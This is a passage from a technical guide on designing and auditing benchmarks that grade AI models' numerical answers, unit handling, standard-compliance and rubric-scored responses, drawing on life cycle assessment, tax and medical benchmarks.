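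A builder can find such faults by submitting the answer key as if it were a model's reply. The SARA key scores 92 out of 96 on its own scorer, which reveals the problem with zeros. The key is in whole dollars, so the builder would also have to submit the same amounts with cents to reveal the problem with decimals.

Replies often contain several numbers, and the program has to pick the right one. In one reply on another tax benchmark, RuleArena, the model wrote that the tax owed was $0 and concluded that the taxpayer was due a refund of $16,387, but the scorer graded the $0. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026), a benchmark of calculations for radiation treatment and imaging, reduces this risk by having the model put its final value and unit in a marked box. The grader reads the last box and rejects a range or a list of alternatives. A pilot still revealed three faults in how the grader read answers.

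A life cycle benchmark should also specify the decimal separator, because "1.234 kg" means just over a kilogram in Britain but more than a tonne in Germany.

### Comparing dimensions

Programs compare units by their *dimensions*. A unit library stores each unit as a list of exponents, one for each base quantity such as mass, length and time. In that order, a kilogram is (1, 0, 0), a metre per second is (0, 1, −1), and a kilowatt-hour and a megajoule are both (1, 2, −2), the dimensions of energy. The library can convert one unit into another only if their lists match. For example, Pint, a Python unit library, returns an error if a user tries to convert inches per minute into joules.

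Programs can check ordinary unit conversions well. Nusrat's grader uses Pint, and in tests it accepted the correct value in an equivalent unit in all 7,334 cases and rejected the reference value in an incompatible unit in all 8,234.

Matching dimensions don't guarantee a correct calculation, however. Suppose a model converts the 250 kWh to 900 MJ but keeps the factor of 0.40, and answers 360 kg. The factor is a mass divided by an energy, so its exponents are (0, −2, 2). Multiplying quantities adds their exponents:

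(1, 2, −2) + (0, −2, 2) = (1, 0, 0)

The result is a mass, as it should be. Dimensional analysis alone passes the answer because kilowatt-hours and megajoules have the same dimensions. The error only appears if the program keeps track of the units themselves:

900 MJ × 0.40 kg/kWh × (1 kWh / 3.6 MJ) = 100 kg

The model's own inputs give 100 kg, so its answer of 360 kg must be wrong. Comparing the answer with this item's golden label would also have caught the error. But a full inventory can have hundreds of lines, and if they don't all have golden labels, the program has to recalculate them from the inputs.

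A program needs the model's working to check units, amounts and balances. The prompt can ask for every input with its unit, or for code. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) had models write a Python function that calculates the answer, so that others could run and inspect it. On the hardest problems, models tended to mix up units in long chains of multiplication, and each mistake carried over into the next step.

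A program can sometimes identify the mistake as well. Nusrat wrote 97 functions that each calculate the wrong answer a particular mistake would produce. On 19 of 20 questions about one type of treatment, Claude Sonnet 5.5's answer matched the result of leaving out the same distance correction. The electricity item could list 360 kg as the result of converting the energy but not the factor.

### What a unit library misses

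Two quantities can have the same dimensions and mean different things. *Systems of quantities*, a documentation page for a C++ unit library, notes that fuel consumption in litres per kilometre has the dimensions of an area. In medicine, the gray measures absorbed radiation dose and the sievert measures a dose adjusted for biological harm. Both are joules per kilogram, and confusing them can endanger patients, so Nusrat's grader treats them as different quantities.

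Measurement specialists call the missing information the *kind of quantity*. According to NIST, adding or comparing two quantities generally makes sense only if they are of the same kind. *A Discipline of Programming with Quantities* (McKeever, 2022) proposes adding a layer of named quantities to dimensional analysis, so that a program would not accept a torque as an amount of work.

Life cycle assessment has several confusions of this type. In the first two rows below, a process emits 90 kg of CO2 and 1 kg of methane. A kilogram of methane warms the climate about as much as 30 kg of CO2 over 100 years, or 80 kg over 20 years.

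| Confusion | Example | Why a unit library passes it |
|---|---|---|
| CO2 and CO2e | 90 kg of CO2, or about 120 kg of CO2e | Both are masses |
| Warming over 100 years and over 20 | About 120 kg of CO2e, or about 170 kg | Both have the same unit |
| Tonnes and short tons | 1,000 kg, or about 907 kg | "Tons" could mean either, so the library may assume the wrong one |
| Per kilogram and per item | 10 kg of CO2e per kilogram of cotton, or 2 kg per 200 g shirt | Many answers leave out "per kilogram" or "per shirt" |

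Writing the last unit in full only partly helps, because a units library cancels the kilograms in "kg CO2e per kg" and leaves a plain number, so the program can't distinguish it from a ratio of two lengths.

A builder can add some of these distinctions to Pint, which lets users define their own conversion rules, called contexts. The builder could set up CO2 and CO2e as separate quantities and allow conversion between them only for a stated warming horizon. But the program still can't tell whether "120 kg" refers to CO2 or CO2e unless the prompt or the reply specifies it.

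### What to store in the item

The item therefore needs to record more than a number and a unit. For the electricity question, the record might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Quantity type | Greenhouse gas emissions in CO2e, 100-year horizon |
| Reference basis | Total for the activity, not per kWh |
| Inputs | 250 kWh; 0.40 kg CO2e per kWh |
| Golden label | 100 kg |
| Accepted units | Grams, kilograms, tonnes; "tons" goes to a person |
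| Tolerance | ±0.5 kg |
| Known wrong answer | 360 kg: energy converted to MJ, factor left per kWh |

The builder can take some of the names from QUDT, a public vocabulary of units, dimensions and kinds of quantity. QUDT began as a NASA project, according to the OPC Foundation's *QUDT syntax reference*. Inputs need the same care as results. In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026) stored each measurement as a value and a unit, and listed the allowed units.

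If the prompt gives the model separate fields for the quantity type, basis, value and unit, the program can compare each one with the record and report a score for each. The grading instructions for finance questions in *Robust Hierarchical Structures for Agentic Document Analysis* (2026) have one score for numerical accuracy and another for units and scale. Separate scores let a developer distinguish a model that calculates badly from one that calculates well but mislabels its results.

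### Choosing a tolerance

The program accepts an answer x if it is close enough to the golden label g:

|x − g| ≤ a + b|g|

The absolute tolerance a is a fixed amount, while the relative tolerance b grows with the label. A relative tolerance suits results that range from grams to tonnes, but it approaches zero as the label does. Bioenergy estimates can fall on either side of zero, so some items also need an absolute tolerance.

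The tolerance should cover the differences that could arise between correct solutions. If the prompt gives the factor as 0.40, everyone uses the same number and only rounding in the calculation matters. If the model has to look up the factor, it may find a more exact figure that rounds to 0.40, anywhere from 0.395 to 0.405. The electricity use may also be rounded to the nearest kilowatt-hour. When quantities are multiplied, their largest relative errors roughly add up:

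b ≈ 0.5/250 + 0.005/0.40 = 0.2% + 1.25% = 1.45%

The item should then accept about 98.5 to 101.5 kg.

Longer calculations are easier to test by simulation. For each type of question, Nusrat took 300 items and randomly changed the decimal inputs by up to 0.05%, 20 times per item, recording the largest change in each answer. The tolerance had to cover that change for 99% of the items, plus the rounding of the final answer. For most question types, the tolerance was 1%. One type needed 2% because solvers also had to round distances partway through.

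When the prompt supplies the data, the tolerance should not reflect how uncertain those data are in the real world. An emission factor might be uncertain by 10%, but that does not justify a 10% error in a calculation that uses the supplied value. A 10% tolerance would also hide mistakes. A model that misreads 100 tonnes as 100 short tons and converts them to tonnes gets 90.7 tonnes, which is only 9.3% too low and would pass. The wider tolerance makes sense only if models may choose between credible sources that differ by that much. Even then, it is usually better to list the acceptable factors and recalculate the result from the one the model chose.

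A builder can test whether an item's tolerance is small enough to reject the mistakes the item is supposed to catch. Nusrat did this for 180 combinations of mistake and difficulty level. If a mistake typically changed the answer by at least twice the tolerance, the grader rejected 71% to 100% of the resulting answers. If the typical change was smaller than the tolerance, the grader rejected at most 48%. It never rejected an answer for omitting either of two small corrections from a full beam calibration. An item has to ask for an intermediate result to catch mistakes like these.

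Some graders instead set the tolerance by the number of decimal places in the answer. *From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) allows ±0.05 for an answer with one decimal place and ±0.005 for an answer with two. This is strict, but a model can widen its own tolerance by rounding more, so the prompt should specify the number of decimal places.

A wider tolerance may not raise scores much. When Ran and colleagues widened it from 5% to 20% on an existing set of atmospheric science questions, the scores of six models rose by only two to three points, because most of the wrong answers were much too far off to pass.

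### Testing balances

A balance test can find errors without a golden label. For a process that doesn't store material, the test is:

|total inputs − total outputs| ≤ t × total inputs

Here t is the tolerance. Burning 100 kg of methane uses about 400 kg of oxygen and produces about 275 kg of CO2 and 225 kg of water, so 500 kg goes in and 500 kg comes out. But life cycle inventories often leave out oxygen from the air. The program would then count 100 kg going in and 500 kg coming out, and flag a correct answer as wrong.

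A carbon balance avoids this problem. Methane is three-quarters carbon by mass, so 100 kg of methane contains 75 kg of carbon. CO2 is 12/44 carbon by mass, so 275 kg of CO2 also contains 75 kg. If a model's answer were 250 kg of CO2, about 7 kg of carbon would be missing. The builder therefore has to state in the item what should balance (total mass, carbon, water or energy) and which flows count.

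The same test works for allocation. In the earlier example with 100 kg of emissions, allocating by mass gave the first product 80 kg, and allocating by sales value gave each product 50 kg. If a model used mass for the first product and sales value for the second, it would assign 130 kg. A program can catch this error because the total exceeds 100 kg, whichever method was right.

Ran and colleagues offer some evidence that balance tests are worth including. On hard problems, models could write each chemical reaction correctly and still fail to conserve mass or elements across the whole set of reactions. But a balance test can miss errors that cancel out. For example, an inventory that counts one waste stream twice and omits another of the same size will still balance.

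### Errors in the reference calculation

The program that calculates the answer key can make the same mistakes as the models. MedCalc-Bench, a widely used test of medical calculation, gives models a patient note and asks for one of 55 scores or measurements. It accepts most numerical answers within 5% of its label. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) estimated that at least 27% of the test labels were wrong or impossible to calculate from the note. Grading against the original labels lowered the scores of leading models by 16 to 23 points.

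Some of the errors in MedCalc-Bench came from GPT-4, which had extracted the patients' data, and others came from the calculators. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) checked the code of all 55 calculators against medical sources and found more than 20 errors. One calculator multiplied in a unit conversion where it should have divided. Another had the molecular weight of bilirubin as 548.66 instead of 584.66, which makes conversions between moles and grams wrong by about 6%. Dimensional analysis can't catch swapped digits, because the constant still has the right unit.

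Checking only the final answer can also miss mistakes in earlier steps. Wang and colleagues removed faulty items from MedCalc-Bench and had a model grade the formula, the extracted data, the arithmetic and the final answer separately. GPT-4o's score fell from 62.7% to 43.6% when every step had to be right. Part of the drop may come from the stricter tolerance or from errors by the model grader.

Writing the reference calculation twice catches programming errors but not a misunderstanding that both versions share. Nusrat's two versions, which followed the same written specification, agreed almost exactly on 60,000 items. But a later reading of the radiation protection report behind some questions showed that one rule in the benchmark differed from the report and that another factor was left open. A life cycle builder should therefore also run the program on worked examples published by someone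 else, such as a completed inventory in a textbook or standard.

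## How can a program check that the required method was followed?

An inventory can have the right units, balance exactly and match the golden label even though the model used a method the standard doesn't allow. To catch this, a builder has to turn the standard into tests that each cover one requirement.

### From clause to test

A single sentence in a standard often contains several requirements. ISO 14044, for example, requires the functional unit to be clearly defined, measurable and consistent with the goal of the study. A program can test whether the functional unit is measurable by looking for a number and a unit of measurement, but it can't determine whether the functional unit is consistent with the goal. The builder therefore splits the sentence and tests each requirement separately.

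The next step is to mark each requirement as mandatory, conditional or optional. In ISO standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. A recommendation often leaves more than one acceptable answer. Xiao and Cai describe a task in SOP-Bench, a benchmark of company procedures. Under the task's policy, suspension is the default for medium-risk cases, but an investigator may choose a warning instead. The answer key has 50 suspensions and 39 warnings for these cases. A checker that accepts only the answer in the key can fail a model for a decision the policy allows.

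Conditional requirements apply only in certain circumstances, and builders can disagree about how to score a report that doesn't address one. Under CONSORT, a checklist for reports of randomised medical trials, authors should report important changes made to the methods after the trial began. If a report mentioned none, *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (He, Bian and colleagues, 2025) counted this as a failure to report. *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles* (Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2025) treated it as "not applicable", and dropped four items of this kind because the model kept marking them as unreported. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* (Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston, 2026) gave "not applicable" items a score of zero, so a trial lost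 points for not reporting events that never happened. The three models it compared disagreed most about whether reports explained why the trial had ended.

A builder can prevent this by recording in the item what triggers the requirement and how to score a missing statement. For allocation, the trigger is a process with more than one product. Srinivasan and colleagues plan a similar fix, in which the model first determines whether the event occurred and only then whether the report describes it.

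Each requirement needs a test. The program can check that a field is filled in, compare a value with a list of allowed ones, recalculate a number or check the order of steps. An expert checks any requirements the program can't. Nam, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation*, sensibly use the simplest check that can settle the question and bring in a person or a model only if the question needs interpretation.

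### Five requirements of ISO 14044

The table below applies these steps to ISO 14044. The Bahamas' standards bureau (BBSQ) released the text of that standard for public comment as *FDBNS 14044:2006* (2025). The table is for a model that fills in named fields instead of writing a report.

| Requirement | Status | What a program can decide | What an expert decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional unit | Mandatory | Quantity and unit present; compared products share the same functional unit; amount of each product recalculates | Whether it reflects what users need from the product |
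| System boundary | Mandatory | Every process on the item's list is marked in or out; every exclusion has a reason | Whether an exclusion would change the conclusions |
| Allocation order | Conditional: a process has several products | Steps considered in order; shares add up to 100% and match the declared method | Whether an earlier step was really impossible |
| Impact method | Mandatory | Method and version on the allowed list; factors match the published ones; results recalculate | Whether the impact categories suit the goal |
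| Sensitivity analysis | Conditional: for example, a public claim that one product is better | Analysis present when triggered; each alternative result recalculates | Whether it varies the assumptions that matter |

For example, if the functional unit is 100 square metres of wall covered for ten years, and a litre of paint covers 10 square metres per coat, a paint that needs three coats requires 30 litres. A program can recalculate that figure from the fields. It can check most of the impact method the same way, because a published method includes its tables of factors.

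Allocation is harder to check because ISO 14044 ranks the options. A study should first try to avoid allocation by dividing the process into sub-processes or by expanding the system to include the co-products' functions. If that fails, it should divide the emissions according to a physical relationship between the products or, if that isn't possible, another relationship such as their sales value. *Attributional and consequential interpretations of the ISO 14044* turns this into a decision tree with questions about whether the process can be subdivided and whether the amount of one co-product can change independently of the others. A program can check that the model's answers to these questions lead to the method it chose, but not that the answers are true.

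In a benchmark, however, the builder chooses the facts of each case. If the item states that a factory meters each production line separately, subdivision is possible, and a program can fail a model that used sales value without first trying subdivision. When items include such facts, a program can look up some of the answers that would otherwise need the expert judgements in the last column.

Each test should also name the edition and clause it comes from, because two builders working from different parts of the same document could otherwise write tests that contradict each other. For example, a 2020 amendment to ISO 14044 added an annex on allocation. In a note in *BS EN ISO 14044:2006+A2:2020* (2020), the UK committee warns that readers could take the annex to rank allocation methods differently from the main text, and advises them to follow the main text.

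The same amendment (ISO, 2020) helps to separate the two halves of the last row by defining a "sensitivity check" as deciding whether the information from a sensitivity analysis is relevant to the conclusions. A program can redo the analysis, but an expert has to do the check.

### Right result, wrong method

A checker that compares only the final number with the golden label can't tell whether a model followed the required method. In the earlier allocation example, 8 kg of one product and 2 kg of another, at four times the price per kilogram, share 100 kg of emissions. If the item requires allocation by sales value, the golden label for the first product is 50 kg. A model that splits the emissions in half also answers 50 kg, so the checker passes it even though it used the wrong method. Another model allocates by sales value but misreads the second price as five times the first. It answers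 44 kg, and the checker fails it without registering that it used the required method.

Better-chosen numbers would reveal which method the first model used. If the second product sold for three times as much, allocation by sales value would give the first product 57 kg, while an even split would still give it 50 kg. For the second model, the item needs separate scores for method and result.

This also happens with real answers. In a tax case that Xiao and Cai examined, Gemma 4 31B added five tax credits and got $8,841 instead of $7,841. Both totals exceeded the $6,382 of tax that the credits could cancel, so the tax came to zero either way and the final answer matched the reference. Any rule with a floor or a cap can hide errors like this, so a benchmark needs some cases in which the limit doesn't apply.

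### Faults in the checkers themselves

Xiao and Cai, who also found LegalBench's deleted decimal points, audited nine benchmarks that ask models to apply written rules to a case. They reported a fault only if they could identify the faulty part and its version, give a complete example, support the finding with a control test or by tracing the source, and say how the fault affected scoring. They proposed a new reference answer only if the information given to the model justified one.

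RuleArena uses a tax form that requires filers to subtract credits from tax and enter zero if the result is negative. The program that produced the reference answers left out the last step. In one case it calculated $7,102 − $8,192 = −$1,090, carried the negative amount forward and arrived at a refund of $387, when the taxpayer owed $703. Correcting this error changed 27 of 300 reference answers and cut Haiku 5.5's lead over Gemma from 14 correct answers to four. Another part of the benchmark, which analyses individual rules, did enter zero, so comparing the two parts would have revealed the mistake. Every floor, cap and exception needs a test case that triggers it.

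DeonticBench includes a reference program for each case, and the outputs of all 618 programs examined passed the benchmark's own scoring. Xiao and Cai still found faults in 20. In one, a taxpayer supporting her father was entitled to two exemptions of $2,000. The program reached the correct total of $4,000 by counting the father twice and omitting the taxpayer. Running it on a taxpayer with no dependants should expose the error, because the one exemption due would be missing. Another program confirmed the correct tax of $7,208 but could also derive $5,820 and $964 from the same facts, because its tax brackets had no lower limits. A builder should therefore check every answer a reference program can produce, as well as whether it can produce the expected one.

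In WorkArena++, a benchmark of office tasks, an agent had to schedule requests no more than an hour apart. The evaluator applied the one-hour limit only to tasks labelled "tight" and a 24-hour limit to all others. This task was labelled "tight priority", so a schedule with a two-hour gap passed. Testing values just inside and just outside each limit would catch this error, and the program should stop when it finds an unknown label instead of applying the looser limit.

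One task in TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates a workplace, required an agent to tell three managers what their equipment would cost and whether it fitted their budgets. Xiao and Cai submitted replies with the expected totals but every budget decision reversed. These replies got full marks, while a set with one total wrong by a dollar lost half its points. For each decision a task requires, the builder should write a reply that is wrong only on that point and confirm that it fails. Another task in the benchmark required correct password records for five users, but its file check accepted five copies of one user's record. A life cycle checker that counted five entries without checking that they covered five different processes would have the same flaw.

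Sometimes the checker enforces a choice that the prompt doesn't specify. RuleArena's airline questions don't state which bags should get the free allowance, and in one case the total was $1,019 or $949 depending on which bags were free. A life cycle assessment item has the same problem if it doesn't specify an allocation method.

Structured answers add a risk because some models will break the format. ConditionalQA's evaluator left missing answers out of the average. Gemma had no valid entry for 53 of 285 questions, and its score fell from 58% to 47% when Xiao and Cai counted those as wrong.

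These findings don't show how common such faults are. The 27 changed references are a full count for one rule in one benchmark, but many of the other findings are single cases that the auditors selected. The auditors used models to help read the material and had no domain experts. The WorkArena++ and TheAgentCompany tests used constructed schedules and replies, so they show what the evaluators would accept, not how often real agents benefit from the faults.

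### Checking whole reports

When a benchmark asks for an ordinary written report, programs can still check much of it. Nam and colleagues planted 27 defects in medical manuscripts and related files. Their programs found all 27 and raised no false alarms on clean versions, while a language model given a single general prompt found 11. The comparison favours the programs because the same team wrote them and planted the defects, and because many of the defects the model missed were not visible in the text. But the programs also caught an error the team had not planted, a claim about predicting outcomes in a study that had measured its subjects only once. A similar check could flag a claim about a product's whole life in a study that leaves out the product's use.

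Other requirements need a model to find the relevant passage, and models have been much better at confirming that a statement is present than at noticing that it is missing. He and colleagues tested 16 models on 150 trial reports, using labels from pairs of methodologists. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the leading models scored nearly 0.89 at identifying properly reported items, but no model scored above 0.385 for items that were missing or inadequate. (The paper's overall scores are slightly higher than these separate scores allow, so the figures are approximate.)

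Kataoka, So and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking*, found the same weakness with PRISMA, a checklist for systematic reviews. Including the checklist in the prompt raised average accuracy from 45% to about 79%, whatever its file format. They then ran one model, Qwen3-Max, on 120 reviews, and it recognised 95.1% of the reported items but flagged only 49.3% of the unreported ones. In all 92 reviews that did not describe how they tabulated or displayed results, it marked that item as reported.

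Error rates like these shrink the differences between scores. If one report meets 90 of 100 requirements and another meets 70, such a checker would score them at about 91 and 82, reducing the gap from 20 points to nine. Scores also depend on which model does the checking. Tsybulnik and colleagues had three models score the same 20 trials, and the average compliance was 81%, 64% and 55%. They had no human ratings to show which model was most accurate.

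Programs also make mistakes when authors imply information or scatter it across a report. In *CheckSupport*, Tripathi, Enwerem and colleagues (2026) built a tool that matched experts on 88% of checklist items, and most of its mistakes involved implied or scattered information. *Compliance of systematic reviews and meta-analyses in ophthalmology with the PRISMA statement* reports that ChatGPT and Gemini had trouble with graphs and gave inconsistent results when they repeated an evaluation.

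Many of these models are now out of date, so a builder should measure the current error rates. The builder can take complete reports, delete one required statement from each and see whether the checker detects the omission. The builder can also require the checker to quote a passage for every requirement it marks as met. A program can then look up the passage, as it does for citations.

### Rubrics from changes that scientists made

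Much professional work follows rules that are not written in any standard. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) recovered some of them from laboratory records. Biologists often adapt a published protocol to a new experiment, and many do so on software made by Benchling, the company behind the benchmark. The team compared published protocols with scientists' modified versions and turned each difference into a question with a weighted rubric, which covers the change and its effects on later steps. For example, a scientist who doubles a sample's volume may also need more of a reagent three steps later.

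At least two reviewers with doctorates and three years' experience rated each task, and the team kept only those with high ratings for relevance, scientific accuracy and overall quality. The final set has 149 tasks from 96 protocols in nine fields, though three of the fields have four tasks or fewer. A model grader gives each criterion 0, 1 or 2 points, and the score is the weighted share of the points available. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, and the other eight models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%.

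This method ties the rubric to work that someone did. But a recorded change doesn't prove that the experiment succeeded or that no other change would have been as good. The scientist may have chosen it because the reagents were on hand. Sivakumar and colleagues did not measure experimental results, and no human experts took the test.

Life cycle assessment has a promising source of the same kind. ISO 14044 requires a panel review for studies behind public claims that one product is better than another, and the report must include the reviewers' comments and the authors' responses. When the authors accepted a comment, the comment identifies a fault in the method and the response describes how they fixed it, which is most of what a rubric needs.

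### Stating a method and applying it well

A checklist can reward a model for naming a method that it applied badly or not at all. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that they measured whether trial reports contained the required elements, not how good those elements were. The models that He and colleagues tested often made a related mistake. They treated a description of how a trial generated its random sequence as proof that the trial had also hidden the sequence from the staff enrolling patients, which is a separate safeguard. Models trained to do well on such a checklist may learn only to add the expected sentences.

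Still, if a report never names its method, a reader can't check whether the authors applied it properly. Judging quality directly is also less reliable than checking whether the method is named. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* (Lai, Lin and Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3-mini-high matched expert reviewers on about 74% of judgements about how well 29 trials had guarded against bias. In 55 of the 74 disagreements the paper analyses, the model had found the same facts as the experts but drew a different conclusion. Trained people disagree on such questions too. Tsybulnik and colleagues cite a study in which two reviewers reached a kappa of only 0.53 on whether trials had concealed the allocation of patients.

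The objection is strong against tests that only look for a statement of the method, and much weaker against tests that recalculate the numbers. If a model's output states that it allocated by mass but its shares match sales value, the program can detect the contradiction. A builder should give credit for a stated method only when the numbers agree with it, and report a separate score for items that check only whether the statement is present.

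Some of the remaining judgements can become items with a golden label if the builder deliberately puts a flaw in the prompt. For example, the prompt could include a comparison of two paints, with a sensitivity analysis that varies the delivery distance but not how long each paint lasts. If the ranking reverses when one paint lasts eight years instead of ten, the model must find that reversal to earn the point, not just write a paragraph headed "Sensitivity analysis".

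## How are open-ended answers graded, and how is the grader tested?

Some items can be answered well in many ways. For example, an item might ask whether a company can use the earlier paint comparison to publish a claim that its paint is better for the climate. The comparison's ranking reverses if the company's paint lasts eight years instead of ten. No single golden label covers every good answer, so the builder needs a rubric and a grader who can apply it.

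### Criteria, weights and negative points

For each criterion in a rubric, the grader decides whether the answer meets it. An invented rubric for the paint item could look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Finds that the ranking reverses if the paint lasts eight years | +8 |
| Points out that the study did not vary the paint's lifetime | +5 |
| Recommends testing the lifetime before making the claim | +3 |
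| Advises the company to publish the claim now | −8 |

The points are weights. A criterion with negative points describes a harmful mistake, so an answer loses points by meeting it. HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, scores each answer like this:

score = Σ w_j z_j / (sum of the positive w_j)

Here w_j is the number of points for criterion j, and z_j is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The positive criteria for the paint item total 16 points. An answer that meets only the first two criteria gets 13/16 = 81%. An answer that meets all four criteria gets (16 − 8)/16 = 50%, and one that only advises publishing the claim gets −50%.

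HealthBench averages the scores of all its conversations and only then limits the result to between 0 and 1 (*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, 2026). The three paint answers average 27%, but they would average 44% if the builder first raised the negative score to zero, which would partly hide the harmful answer.

If the score is a weighted sum, an answer can still make up for a serious omission with several minor points. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark with 30 criteria per case, gives no credit to answers that cover too few of them. A life cycle rubric could instead fail any answer that misses a criterion experts consider critical.

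Experts applying a rubric should not see the model's name. General marks, like those in Donaldson and colleagues' study, are quick to give but, unlike marks for separate criteria, don't show what was wrong. A rubric can also miss errors that its authors didn't foresee, so graders need a way to report other serious mistakes.

Models can help write the grading criteria. For *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan. GPT-5.5 drafted the changes with sources, a specialist physician accepted or revised each one, and two other physicians reviewed the result. The specialists rewrote only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch. The model tended to add detail, while the physicians adjusted points, split criteria that combined several requirements and removed redundant ones.

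### HealthBench

OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 physicians practising in 60 countries, according to HTN's *openai introduces healthbench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health ai systems* (2025). It has 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with its own rubric written by physicians. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria in total, with a median of 11 per conversation. GPT-4.1 judges each answer against one criterion at a time.

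OpenAI compared this grader with physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, describe the data, which contain 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case pairs one answer with one criterion, and usually two physicians judged it. GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709. The F1 score for a verdict such as "met" is:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

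TP is the number of times the grader correctly gives that verdict, FP the times it gives it wrongly, and FN the times it should give it but doesn't. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would match their verdicts 77% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only 0.44.

GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other (the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases). *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the comparison on 3,000 cases and got almost the same macro F1, 0.707. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) recounts a similar result from MedHELM, another medical benchmark, where a panel of models agreed with clinicians slightly better than clinicians agreed with each other (0.47 against 0.43).

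A grader can match the experts' level of agreement and still be unfair, because a single model can repeat the same error thousands of times, while physicians' errors may vary from one person to the next. OpenAI's comparison also covered only 34 criteria shared by many conversations, not those written for one conversation.

Hisada and colleagues tested nine grader set-ups on 997 criteria of the second kind. They compared the graders' verdicts with physicians' verdicts, after resolving the physicians' disagreements. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, scored 0.851 on a balanced F1 measure, level with Claude Opus 5.5 (0.850) and ahead of GPT-6.1-Sol (0.795). Two physicians compared with each other reached 0.756, but this comparison favours the models, because each physician was scored against a colleague's original verdicts rather than the resolved ones. The results still suggest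 that a builder should test several graders before paying for the largest. Other laboratories can also repeat the test more easily with a model that anyone can download.

When the team used the same grader to regrade the same answers against the same criteria, 7.3% of the verdicts changed. Repeated grading can measure this additional source of chance variation.

Even a grader that applies a rubric perfectly will give wrong scores if the rubric is wrong. More than a third of the problems that Hisada and colleagues fixed during quality control came from HealthBench itself. One criterion deducted eight points for desirable first-aid advice, and one rubric gave seven points and deducted ten for stopping the same medicine. Translation caused further errors. In one translated rubric for a patient with chest pain, a criterion required Brazilian emergency numbers, and none of 54 answers met it. With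 the Japanese number in the criterion, 48 did. A life cycle rubric written for one country's rules could likewise fail answers that are correct elsewhere.

### HealthBench's successors

In 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which tests answers to clinicians instead of the public. It has 525 cases, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). According to the abstract reproduced by the aggregator Wizwand, at least three physicians wrote and revised each rubric in three phases, and OpenAI chose many cases that were hard for its recent models. Choosing hard cases tends to raise the share of faulty answer keys, so the extra review is useful.

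OpenAI also asked physicians to answer the cases in their own specialty, with unlimited time and web access. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* reports that GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's product for clinicians, scored higher than the physicians. The result calls for some caution because OpenAI made both the product and the test.

The new benchmark also corrects for length. A long answer can meet more criteria just by mentioning more things. The adjusted score is:

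adjusted score = s − 0.0000294 × (length in characters − 2,000)

The length adjustment subtracts about three percentage points from the original score for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000. In the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), the tested model's answers averaged about 4,400 characters and lost about seven points, while GPT-5.6-sol's averaged 3,100 and lost about three. The adjustment discourages padding, but it also penalises answers that need the extra space, so a builder should publish both the original and adjusted scores.

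OpenAI has since added a benchmark for mental health conversations, developed with more than 80 licensed experts (OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026)).

### What happens when the grader changes

A weak grader can change which model comes first. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) shows this with Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems. A mathematician checked every problem, repaired the faulty ones where possible and set aside 247 that a grader couldn't score by comparing final answers. The revised set is called Omni-MATH-2. Five models answered the other 4,181 problems, and two model graders, Omni-Judge and the newer GPT-5 mini, marked the answers against the key. The makers of the original benchmark had trained Omni-Judge for this purpose.

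| Model | Accuracy with Omni-Judge | Accuracy with GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% |

Gemini rose from third place to first. The gap between the graders was also larger on hard problems. For Gemini, it was 3.3 points on the easiest quarter of problems and 12 on the hardest quarter.

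To find out which grader was right, two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the graders disagreed. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the cases where both the problem and the answer key were sound. Its usual error was failing to recognise that two expressions were equal. In one case it rejected (3 + √93)/6 because the key had 1/2 + √93/6.

GPT-5's total score was nearly the same whether Omni-Judge or GPT-5 mini graded it, although the two graders disagreed on 8% of its answers. The scores suggest that Omni-Judge rejected about 190 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted and accepted about 150 that GPT-5 mini rejected, so most of the differences cancelled out. Similar totals from two graders are therefore weak evidence that either grader is accurate.

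The audit covered only one model's answers, and that model comes from the same developer as the grader that did better. It also couldn't detect errors that both graders made. Ballon and colleagues found some of these shared errors among the problems they had set aside. For 28 of the 61 problems that originally came with a picture, GPT-5 correctly replied that it lacked the information to answer. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong.

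### One prompt or several?

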